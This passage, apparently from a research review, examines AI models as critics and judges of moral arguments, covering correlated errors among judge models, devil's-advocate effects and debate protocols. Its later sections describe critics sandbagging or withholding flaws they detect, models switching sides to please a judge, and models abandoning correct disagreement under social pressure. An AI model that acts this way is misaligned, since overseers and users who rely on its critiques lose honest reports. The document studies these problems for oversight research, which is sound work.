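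The trained judge might have learned to recognise AI writing instead of bad reasoning. That would work quite well in LMCA, because AI models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak objections and the researchers' own long objections are almost always strong. To test this, the researchers had the judge rate reworded objections and Mandarin translations. It kept its advantage over the untrained model on the reworded objections, but in Mandarin it did worse in two of the five divisions, possibly because training stopped too early. In one of the other divisions, training for four times as long cut the error on Mandarin objections from 0.084 to 0.055.

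These results show that the judge had not merely memorised the wording of good and bad objections. It could still be relying on a simple rule that works despite rewording and translation, such as giving a low mark to any objection that accuses an author of ignoring complexity. That rule would often be right, but it would fail when an author really had ignored a complication.

The same researchers found that reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050. The test was small, but it suggests that extra reasoning may help newer models more than it helped 2025 models.

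Developers could use such a judge to train other models to write better arguments. The researchers expect this to be difficult, because a model in training would probably exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a related experiment with a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B. The model wrote arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, compared the arguments in pairs, and earned a reward for those it judged better.

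The model judged arguments reasonably well. On a separate set of short arguments that people had already scored, it agreed with people's preference in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a consistent answer. After training, swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

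Its moral judgment did not improve. When the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A larger model might do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model will learn to reach better conclusions from a judge that rates arguments sensibly.

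### Writing objections

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, some of whom tried GPT-4 for the first time during the interview. None thought that the models of the time could reliably help with the most demanding parts of their work. The philosophers complained that the models hardly objected to anything and summarised every side of a question without judging between them. One called the models "cowardly". The philosophers also found that the models waited for instructions, showed no curiosity, and apologised and changed their answers as soon as anyone challenged them, which means an author could have talked them out of any objection.

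By 2026, models would write objections for as long as anyone kept asking, but many of the objections were bad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models play a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One player defines a concept, the other describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. The 20 concepts included moral ones such as lying, cheating, consenting and forgiving. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote the starting definitions, and AI models did everything after that.

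The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% when it judged the same counterexamples. The model disagreed with 108 of the five people's 300 verdicts, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

These numbers imply that an individual expert agreed with Claude Opus 4.5 only 47% of the time when it accepted a counterexample, but 90% of the time when it rejected one. The model's rejections were therefore much more reliable than its acceptances. It was judging its own work, which may have made it more generous.

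The experts often disagreed with one another too. Two experts gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, depending on the pair. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, which is within that range, but its verdicts were much too lenient.

One of its good counterexamples concerned the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. A stressed professional poker player may not be having fun, but poker is still a game. All five experts accepted this counterexample. Another described children playing make-believe without fixed rules, which four of the five experts rejected because they did not think this was a game. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it, saying that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify such play as a game. Under LMCA's rules, this appeal to authority would get no credit for strength.

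The objections got worse as the game went on. When Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself, it accepted 69% of the first counterexamples but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. When three other models took turns in random order for 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 48% of their counterexamples at the start and 9% at the end. The true figures are probably lower, since the experts were much stricter.

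Some decline is natural, because the first few objections deal with the obvious faults. But by Claude Opus 4.5's own ratings, the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after about two rounds, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The models often responded to objections, including bad ones, by adding exceptions. If someone repaired the case for the kidney lottery this way, the lottery might give every patient the same chance except the dying, the very old, people who had already had a transplant, and so on. Each exception might be reasonable, but the argument would no longer explain why a lottery was fair.

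The instructions asked for a new counterexample in every round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models would stop when they had no good ones left. Drucker and Mahowald also did not test people under the same conditions, and people might run out of good counterexamples too. Still, anyone who uses a model to test a moral principle should let it report that it has found nothing, and should not treat the number of objections as a measure of how bad the principle is.

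The Conceptual Reasoning Index does not yet measure how well models write objections, but Cooper and colleagues hope to add such a measure. In their method, one model writes a new objection to a text from LMCA, and another rates it after seeing how experts rated the existing objections. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate. The rating model would have to be stricter than Claude Opus 4.5 was in the counterexample game, or a model could score well by writing objections that experts would reject.

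### Finding the argument first

Before a model can write a good objection, it has to work out what the argument is. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on arguments from three encyclopedia articles about the main theories of ethics. Each model had to work out either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. Answers were scored from 0 to 1, and models lost marks for missing correct claims and for adding wrong ones. The models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51.

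Those scores make the models look worse than they were. If the correct conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, a model that listed these as two separate conclusions could get no marks. Models also lost marks for offering several conclusions when the researchers wanted only one. Telling the models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.510 to 0.662 and improved other models' scores by similar amounts.

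When Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, the models found the conclusion about as well as before, and some did better. The models evidently knew these famous arguments already. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could reconstruct a new argument. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison, and the AI judge that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a person.

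### Answering objections

How well an author model defends its argument may decide whether an objection succeeds, regardless of how good the objection is. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how nine models defended their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer.

The researchers chose questions to suit each argument, following the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues, who catalogued common types of argument and the questions that test them. For example, if a model's answer defends the kidney lottery by comparing it to the random selection of jurors, that is an argument from analogy, so the answer must address whether kidneys and jury service differ in any way that matters. If the answer claims that a lottery would increase trust in hospitals, it must address how likely that is. Because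 the questions depend on the argument, the standard is the same whatever moral theory the answer favours.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers on whether their claims were believable, relevant and enough to support the conclusion. They agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a defence had failed on any of these points, and people settled the disagreements.

Most of the defences held up, with 18.2% failing on at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed in more than half of their cases and together accounted for about two thirds of all failures. GPT-5.4 did best, failing in 1.0% of its cases, though it was also one of the judges. The models failed mainly because they gave too little support for their conclusions, and almost never because their answers were irrelevant. The weak answers contained more words such as "might" and "may". Models more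 often weakened their original claim than contradicted themselves or gave up their argument, which happened in only 2.1% of cases.

Henselmans and colleagues see this as evasion, but they acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish it from a justified concession. That is a serious limitation in ethics. If a defender of the lottery hears about the man with cancer and then restricts the lottery to patients who would live at least another year, they have learned something from the objection. Someone who says that the lottery "might be fair in some circumstances" has only made the claim harder to attack. Both have weakened their original claim, so a judge has to decide whether the new version is better.

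The researchers also compared the reasoning that each model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. They left out GPT-5.4 because its reasoning was encrypted. The other eight models each used a different type of argument in their justification than in their reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas, and Llama 3.3 did so on 42%. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all the arguments on its own.

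Suppose a model favours a kidney lottery because of the weight it gives to equality, but its published argument is that the lottery will increase trust in hospitals. A critic who refutes the prediction about trust has shown that the published argument fails, which is useful to know whatever the argument's source. But the model's verdict might not change, because it did not depend on that prediction. Anyone relying on the verdict would also want critics to test the reasoning that produced it, which outsiders cannot do if the model is encrypted.

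### Competence and imitation

A model might do well on all these tests by imitating good moral reasoning. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university and a co-author of the paper, does not think current models have moral competence but says future ones might.

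Models are trained on the well-known moral cases and what philosophers wrote about them, so a good answer to a famous case proves little. Haas and colleagues want tests to use unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to vary the details and format of each question. A competent model should judge lying to one's spouse more acceptable if the aim is to keep a party secret, but not if the lie happens on a Monday.

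Researchers could test critics in the same way. A model's rating of an objection to the kidney lottery should stay the same if they change the patients' names, and should change if they alter how many years each patient would gain. The rewording test for the trained judge included only changes that should not matter, not small changes that turn a good objection into a bad one.

Henselmans and colleagues think their results count against the strongest version of the facsimile problem, in which an imitator's argument would collapse as soon as someone questioned its individual steps. Most of the defences did not collapse, but the questions were adapted to each dilemma from a published catalogue, and a model could have learned what a good answer to such questions usually looks like. New objections from a hostile philosopher would be a harder test.

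Imitation is less of a problem when a model writes objections than when it rates them, because people can judge an objection on its merits however the model arrived at it. The poker player is a good counterexample even if Claude Opus 4.5 found it by copying a pattern. But people would use ratings mainly to decide which objections to read, so they would seldom check the ones that a model had rated poorly. If a model has only learned what experts say about familiar arguments, its ratings will be least reliable for arguments that are really new. Developers could measure this problem by having experts rate objections to newly invented arguments, then comparing the model's errors on those objections with its errors on objections to arguments from well-known books.

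## Is a critic independent if it was trained like the author?

Even a capable critic adds little if it misses the same flaws as the author. Suppose an author model defends a kidney lottery among everyone on the waiting list, but its argument omits patients who could not afford the tests needed to join the list. A second copy of the model will probably fail to flag the omission. This is correlated error, in which two systems make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. A critic from another company might do better, but the evidence suggests the difference is smaller than most people would expect.

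### How models come to share mistakes

Developers first pretrain a model, which means they train it to predict enormous amounts of text. Much of this text comes from the same public websites and books, whichever company trains the model. If those sources rarely mention people who never reach a waiting list, models from every company will be less likely to bring them up.

Later training can make the author and critic more alike. Developers reward answers that human raters like or that follow written rules, and most companies want their models to be polite, balanced and inoffensive. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. One company may also own both the author and the critic. If its rules require both models to treat a moral question as settled, neither is likely to challenge the accepted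 answer.

*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, cites an audit that traced similar behaviour across model families to shared pretraining text, distillation and later training. The audit also found that a model judging another model's work was more likely to approve too much of it when the two were more dependent on each other.

### Measuring shared mistakes

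Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used multiple-choice questions and defined similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and each question has five options. Both would be right 64% of the time, and they would choose the same wrong option another 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models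 that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, partly because those models were often more accurate. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version.

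If a judge model has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging, it will mark the false answer as correct, even if it doesn't recognise or prefer the output of related models. Similarly, a critic may approve a bad moral argument because it has learned to accept the same faulty step as the author.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. This is a correlation, so it does not show what caused the similarity.

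Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in a study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing at random among them would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Unlike correlation coefficients, these percentages would not be zero for unrelated models.

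Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

The chance figures are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may both think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts the baseline for how attractive each wrong answer is. Errors in the tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such extreme agreement to flaws in the test.

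### Newer models

More recent studies have found the same pattern in much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases where the preferred response was known. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent. For estimating an average error rate, the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

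Using models from rival companies did little to make their errors more independent. Among the six leading models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's models with one another. The correlation between the leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, because accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question when the key is wrong.

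Weak models can share errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, 30 estimates from different models were only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

### What five critics are worth

Suppose five critics examine an argument with a serious flaw, and each has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If they err independently, the probability that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024.

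Now suppose that with probability 0.6 the critics all share one outcome, so they either all find the flaw or all miss it, and that otherwise they err independently. The probability that all five miss it is then

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.18.

Adding critics hardly reduces this number, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. The first term stays at 0.18, so even a thousand critics would still miss the flaw 18% of the time.

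Suppose again that half of all arguments are flawed and that critics never reject a sound one. An argument that passes one critic then has a 23% chance of being flawed. If it passes five independent critics, the chance falls to about 0.2%, but if the five critics are dependent, it falls only to about 15%.

In this example, the correlation between any two critics' misses is 0.6, close to what Hossain and colleagues found in the three leading models. But pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the critics fail together. Chen (2026) proved this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely, but they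 suggest that some problems make all the models fail together, as in the example.

Critics have an advantage over voters because a single critic can be enough to expose an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If one critic out of 15 notices the patients who never joined the waiting list, the judge will hear about them, but must still recognise that this one unusual objection matters more than the 14 familiar ones.

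### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Comparing two critics' lists of flaws seems to let us estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one critic finds 20 flaws in a long argument for the lottery and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second critic found 12 of the first critic's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, then its 15 imply a total of

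20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The critics have found 23 different flaws between them, so only two seem to be left.

This reasoning assumes that the second critic is as likely to find a flaw the first critic missed as one the first critic found. If both critics learned from texts that leave out people outside the waiting list, neither will find any flaw that concerns those people. There could be 15 such flaws, making the true total 40, and the formula would still give 25. Worse, the more the two lists overlap, the fewer flaws seem to remain. If the first critic had also found all 15 of the flaws the second critic found, the formula would have given zero remaining flaws.

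*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a refined version of the formula to estimate how many betting markets two automated searches had missed, and warns that dependence between the searches makes the estimate too low. The estimate can be too low even with unrelated critics, because both will find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. People should therefore treat 25 as close to a minimum. But the estimate can also be too high, for example if one critic looks mainly for false statistics and the other for invalid steps, because their lists will then overlap very little.

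### Do models make the same arguments?

Multiple-choice tests show only that models share wrong answers, while a moral critic has to come up with considerations. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by five leading models on the same public questions. The human essays included 1,039 short responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times*. The researchers counted a main argument as unique if substantially the same argument appeared nowhere else in its group, and they compared groups of equal size. They found that 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

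One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop worrying about total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers said something similar. Another of the nine wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred, and that psychology alone cannot explain them.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The newspaper invited its writers, presumably in part because they would disagree. The researchers also selected one representative argument for each model from several essays, which left out any unusual argument the model made only once.

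A related dispute shows why it matters to compare models with humans. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticised an earlier claim that models converge on the same ideas. That claim relied on a similarity threshold, and they found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas passed it just because they answered the same prompt. Kim, Chang and colleagues had human responses to compare with, which the earlier work lacked.

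Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that better prompts make models' responses more varied. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, a higher share than for people. But each model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. A developer can therefore get many more objections by asking for variety, but the rarest human objections are still the most likely to be missing.

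Automated judges may then discard some of the unusual arguments that do appear. The researchers tried six evaluators, including one designed to assess the quality of arguments, and all six tended to prefer essays with common main arguments to essays with unique ones. A common argument may be better, but if developers use such an evaluator to select the ten best objections out of a hundred, they may lose the variety they asked for.

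### Why a shared outlook matters more in ethics

If models all overestimate how long a transplanted kidney lasts, hospital records will eventually reveal the error, but the records won't reveal that the models all give too little weight to the years a patient could gain. People usually discover a moral mistake because someone disagrees and explains why. When critics all have the same moral outlook, that disagreement may never occur, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

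Some evidence suggests that models share a moral outlook. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults, using a theory that divides moral concerns into categories called foundations. Most models gave more weight than the public to the foundations associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives, and more capable models differed more from the public. This does not show that the models were mistaken, since the public may be wrong. The study also found consistent differences between companies' models, so a critic from a rival company could still add something.

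Comparing only critics' verdicts can miss a shared outlook. Machidon (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 moral cases and give their reasons in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. The models often agreed with most of the people, but differed systematically from them in how often they appealed to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. Two critics could therefore agree with the public about every familiar case and still share a habit of reasoning that leads both to the wrong verdict on a new one.

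*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 AI judges graded essays from the Thai bar exam. The regulations did not settle one grading question, and one human examiner interpreted it differently from the other two. Of the AI judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two who agreed, and none consistently followed the third. If AI judges had replaced the examiners, the minority interpretation would have disappeared without anyone arguing against it.

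The problem could also grow with each generation of models. If people increasingly learn moral arguments from models, their essays and feedback will pass the same outlook on to the models trained on them. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in ethics.

### Human experts share training too

Moral philosophers read many of the same books, study in a small number of departments and publish in the same journals, so their errors are not independent either. But studies in other fields suggest that human experts are much less alike than current models are.

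The closest evidence comes from scientific refereeing. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some by human referees and some by three AI models. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human referee for each paper averaged 48.2%. But the criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human referees.

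Models' errors are also more correlated than people's in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The evidence here includes no comparable study of moral philosophers, and the gap between models and philosophers could be smaller.

People may also be losing some of their advantage by using AI. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often referees of the same paper raised the same problems at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one, and the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than unflagged pairs. Overlap also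 rose among unflagged reviews, so detectable AI use doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Measuring dependence and reducing it

Dependence would be less dangerous if people knew its extent. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share. A developer could do this for moral critics by planting invalid steps and false statistics, or by comparing the critics' ratings of objections with the expert ratings in LMCA. Without trusted answers, a developer can still measure how much critics' objections overlap, but cannot tell whether they agree because they are right or because they share a bias. Critics whose mistakes on planted errors are independent may still share moral assumptions.

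Another remedy is to use a critic from a different model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on problems with known answers. Models were more useful for checking solutions from other families than for checking their own or those from the same family, and the benefit was smaller when the two models were more similar. Stronger models were also more likely to approve a wrong solution if it came from their own family.

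*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model from the author.

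These results fit the high correlations between rival companies' models. A critic from another family is a better check than the author itself, but a third or fourth leading model may add little to the second. Using a critic from another country does not seem to help either. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, a task with no right answer. After allowing for sentence position and length, they found that pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country. Two models from 2026 typically agreed about three times as much as two from 2024, and over four times as much as two human readers.

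Weaker models make mistakes that are more independent, but they also make mistakes more often. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. That difference could be due to chance, but variety may help more on moral questions if the strongest models have less of an advantage there.

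Developers could also train critics on different data, such as the writings of moral traditions that are rare in ordinary training text. They could give each critic different rules of reasoning, as in the proposal to choose among such rules by their record. None of these experiments tested either idea on moral arguments. Telling one model to play different people is a weak substitute. When Kim, Chang and colleagues gave models the main argument, background and tone of different human writers, 18.4% of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% for people who argued for a shared conclusion.

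A human critic is the best-supported addition to a panel of AI critics. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, about a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and a single AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of a given human referee's points, so people and models evidently miss different things. To keep that benefit, the human critic of a kidney lottery should write down objections before reading the models' objections.

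## Will an AI critic press its best objections?

An AI critic can detect that the case for a kidney lottery leaves out patients who never reached the waiting list, but still not tell the judge, or mention it only briefly after two paragraphs of praise. Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in their summarising models, which seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

An AI critic's objection may be weak for four likely reasons. The critic may be unable to find a better one. It may argue badly for a side it does not hold. Its training may have taught it to please whoever reads the objection. Or it may be holding back on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The judge sees the same weak objection in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a more capable critic can find better objections, but it may also be better at working out what the judge wants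 to hear.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Most AI critics are devil's advocates, told to attack an argument whatever they would otherwise say about it. The Catholic Church introduced the practice in 1587, when it began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks it works badly. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in Spirituality & Health, she describes two experiments that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters.

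In one of them, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They all started with a low figure. The experimenters had scripted the messages that seemed to come from the rest of the group, and in some groups one member argued for a high figure. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it. The arguments were identical in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

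Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when she believes what she argues. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant suggested solutions. In every group that had a dissenter, an accomplice typed the same script. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Sincere dissent produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than any kind of devil's advocacy. An advocate known to believe her own case did no better than the other two kinds. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't persuade a role-player to change position.

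Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also found, among 201 employees and managers, that members who really disagreed did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

Nemeth's experiments measured how listeners respond to dissent. The scripts were identical, so the experiments cannot show whether a devil's advocate thinks of worse objections. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for things they did not believe, and produced superficial or unpersuasive counterarguments. Assigning someone to object may therefore weaken the objections as well as make listeners less attentive.

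A devil's advocate still seems better than no opposition. Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk later summarised the research as showing that groups do better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative.

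An AI model can play the part too. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, encourage quiet members, or suggest an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups and in 32.6% of the groups without GPT-5. Most participants with AI help received a devil's advocate message, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the summaries and encouragement. The groups also only needed to pool facts they already had, whereas someone reconsidering the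 lottery may have to give up a conviction.

People who read an AI critic's objections usually know that somebody asked for them. If Nemeth's results carry over, some readers will respond by thinking up new defences of the lottery. Choosing a critic that actually rejects the lottery might not help, since the sincere devil's advocate did no better than the insincere ones. Instead of assigning a side, the developer may do better to ask the critic what it thinks of the argument and let it agree, as Elasky and colleagues did with programming problems. Any objections would then at least be the critic's own. Nemeth's dissenters all appeared to be human, so we can only guess whether readers would treat an AI's verdict as sincere.

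### Models arguing against their own verdicts

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied AI debaters arguing for things they do not believe. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. They therefore counted an answer as a "belief" if it stayed the same, a measure they call relatively weak.

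The models then debated one another in three turns each, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In one format, they wrote their arguments at the same time, and each argued both sides of every question. All four were more persuasive on the side that matched their own belief.

The judge's own beliefs may explain much of this apparent evidence for using sincere critics. In these debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever debater argued for it. Suppose all four debaters and the judge think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, and the judge always votes that way. Each debater will then win whenever it argues for its own belief and lose whenever it argues against it, however good its arguments are. Models seem to share many moral views, and Carro and colleagues agree that the judge's beliefs probably played a substantial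 part.

The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which were which. It tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. So the models may have argued at least as well against their own beliefs and still lost. An AI devil's advocate might then write good objections that fail because the judge disagrees with them. But GPT-5-chat may simply have preferred more elaborate arguments, and the experiment had no human judges.

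The researchers sometimes described the judge to a model as someone who would disagree with its belief, then let the model choose its side. One model, for example, had ranked doing one's duty above retribution, so they told it the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

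Switching sides was a sensible way to win, since the task was to persuade the judge. But a critic of the kidney lottery could also choose its objections to suit the judge. If it knew the judge was a utilitarian, it might talk only about the years of life that a lottery wastes and leave out a fairness objection it considered stronger. A developer can make this harder by telling the critic nothing about the judge.

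### Who speaks first

A critic may also drop a good objection because of when it has to speak. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three models 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas were ones on which the forum's users disagreed most. The models had to say who was to blame in each case and could discuss it for up to four rounds.

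In one format, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave a verdict on 1,000 dilemmas before seeing the other's. They agreed at once on 66.1%. Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of all 1,000 dilemmas and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. Since they initially disagreed on only 339, Claude changed its verdict in about five out of six disagreements and GPT-4.1 in about one out of eleven. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of 1,000 dilemmas.

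GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, 24 percentage points more than when they answered independently. So in roughly a quarter of the dilemmas, GPT-4.1 seems to have dropped a disagreement it would have expressed if it hadn't seen Claude's verdict. When Claude spoke second, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time, less than when they answered independently. The dilemmas were the same in every format.

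An AI critic normally reads the author's argument before responding, and GPT-4.1 tended to go along when it was in that position. A simple precaution is to ask the critic how hospitals should allocate kidneys before showing it the case for a lottery. If it favours giving kidneys to those who would gain most, then finds little to object to in the argument, the judge can ask why its position changed. The argument may have been convincing. The dilemmas used to test the models have no verified answers, so nobody can say how often the models were wrong to give way.

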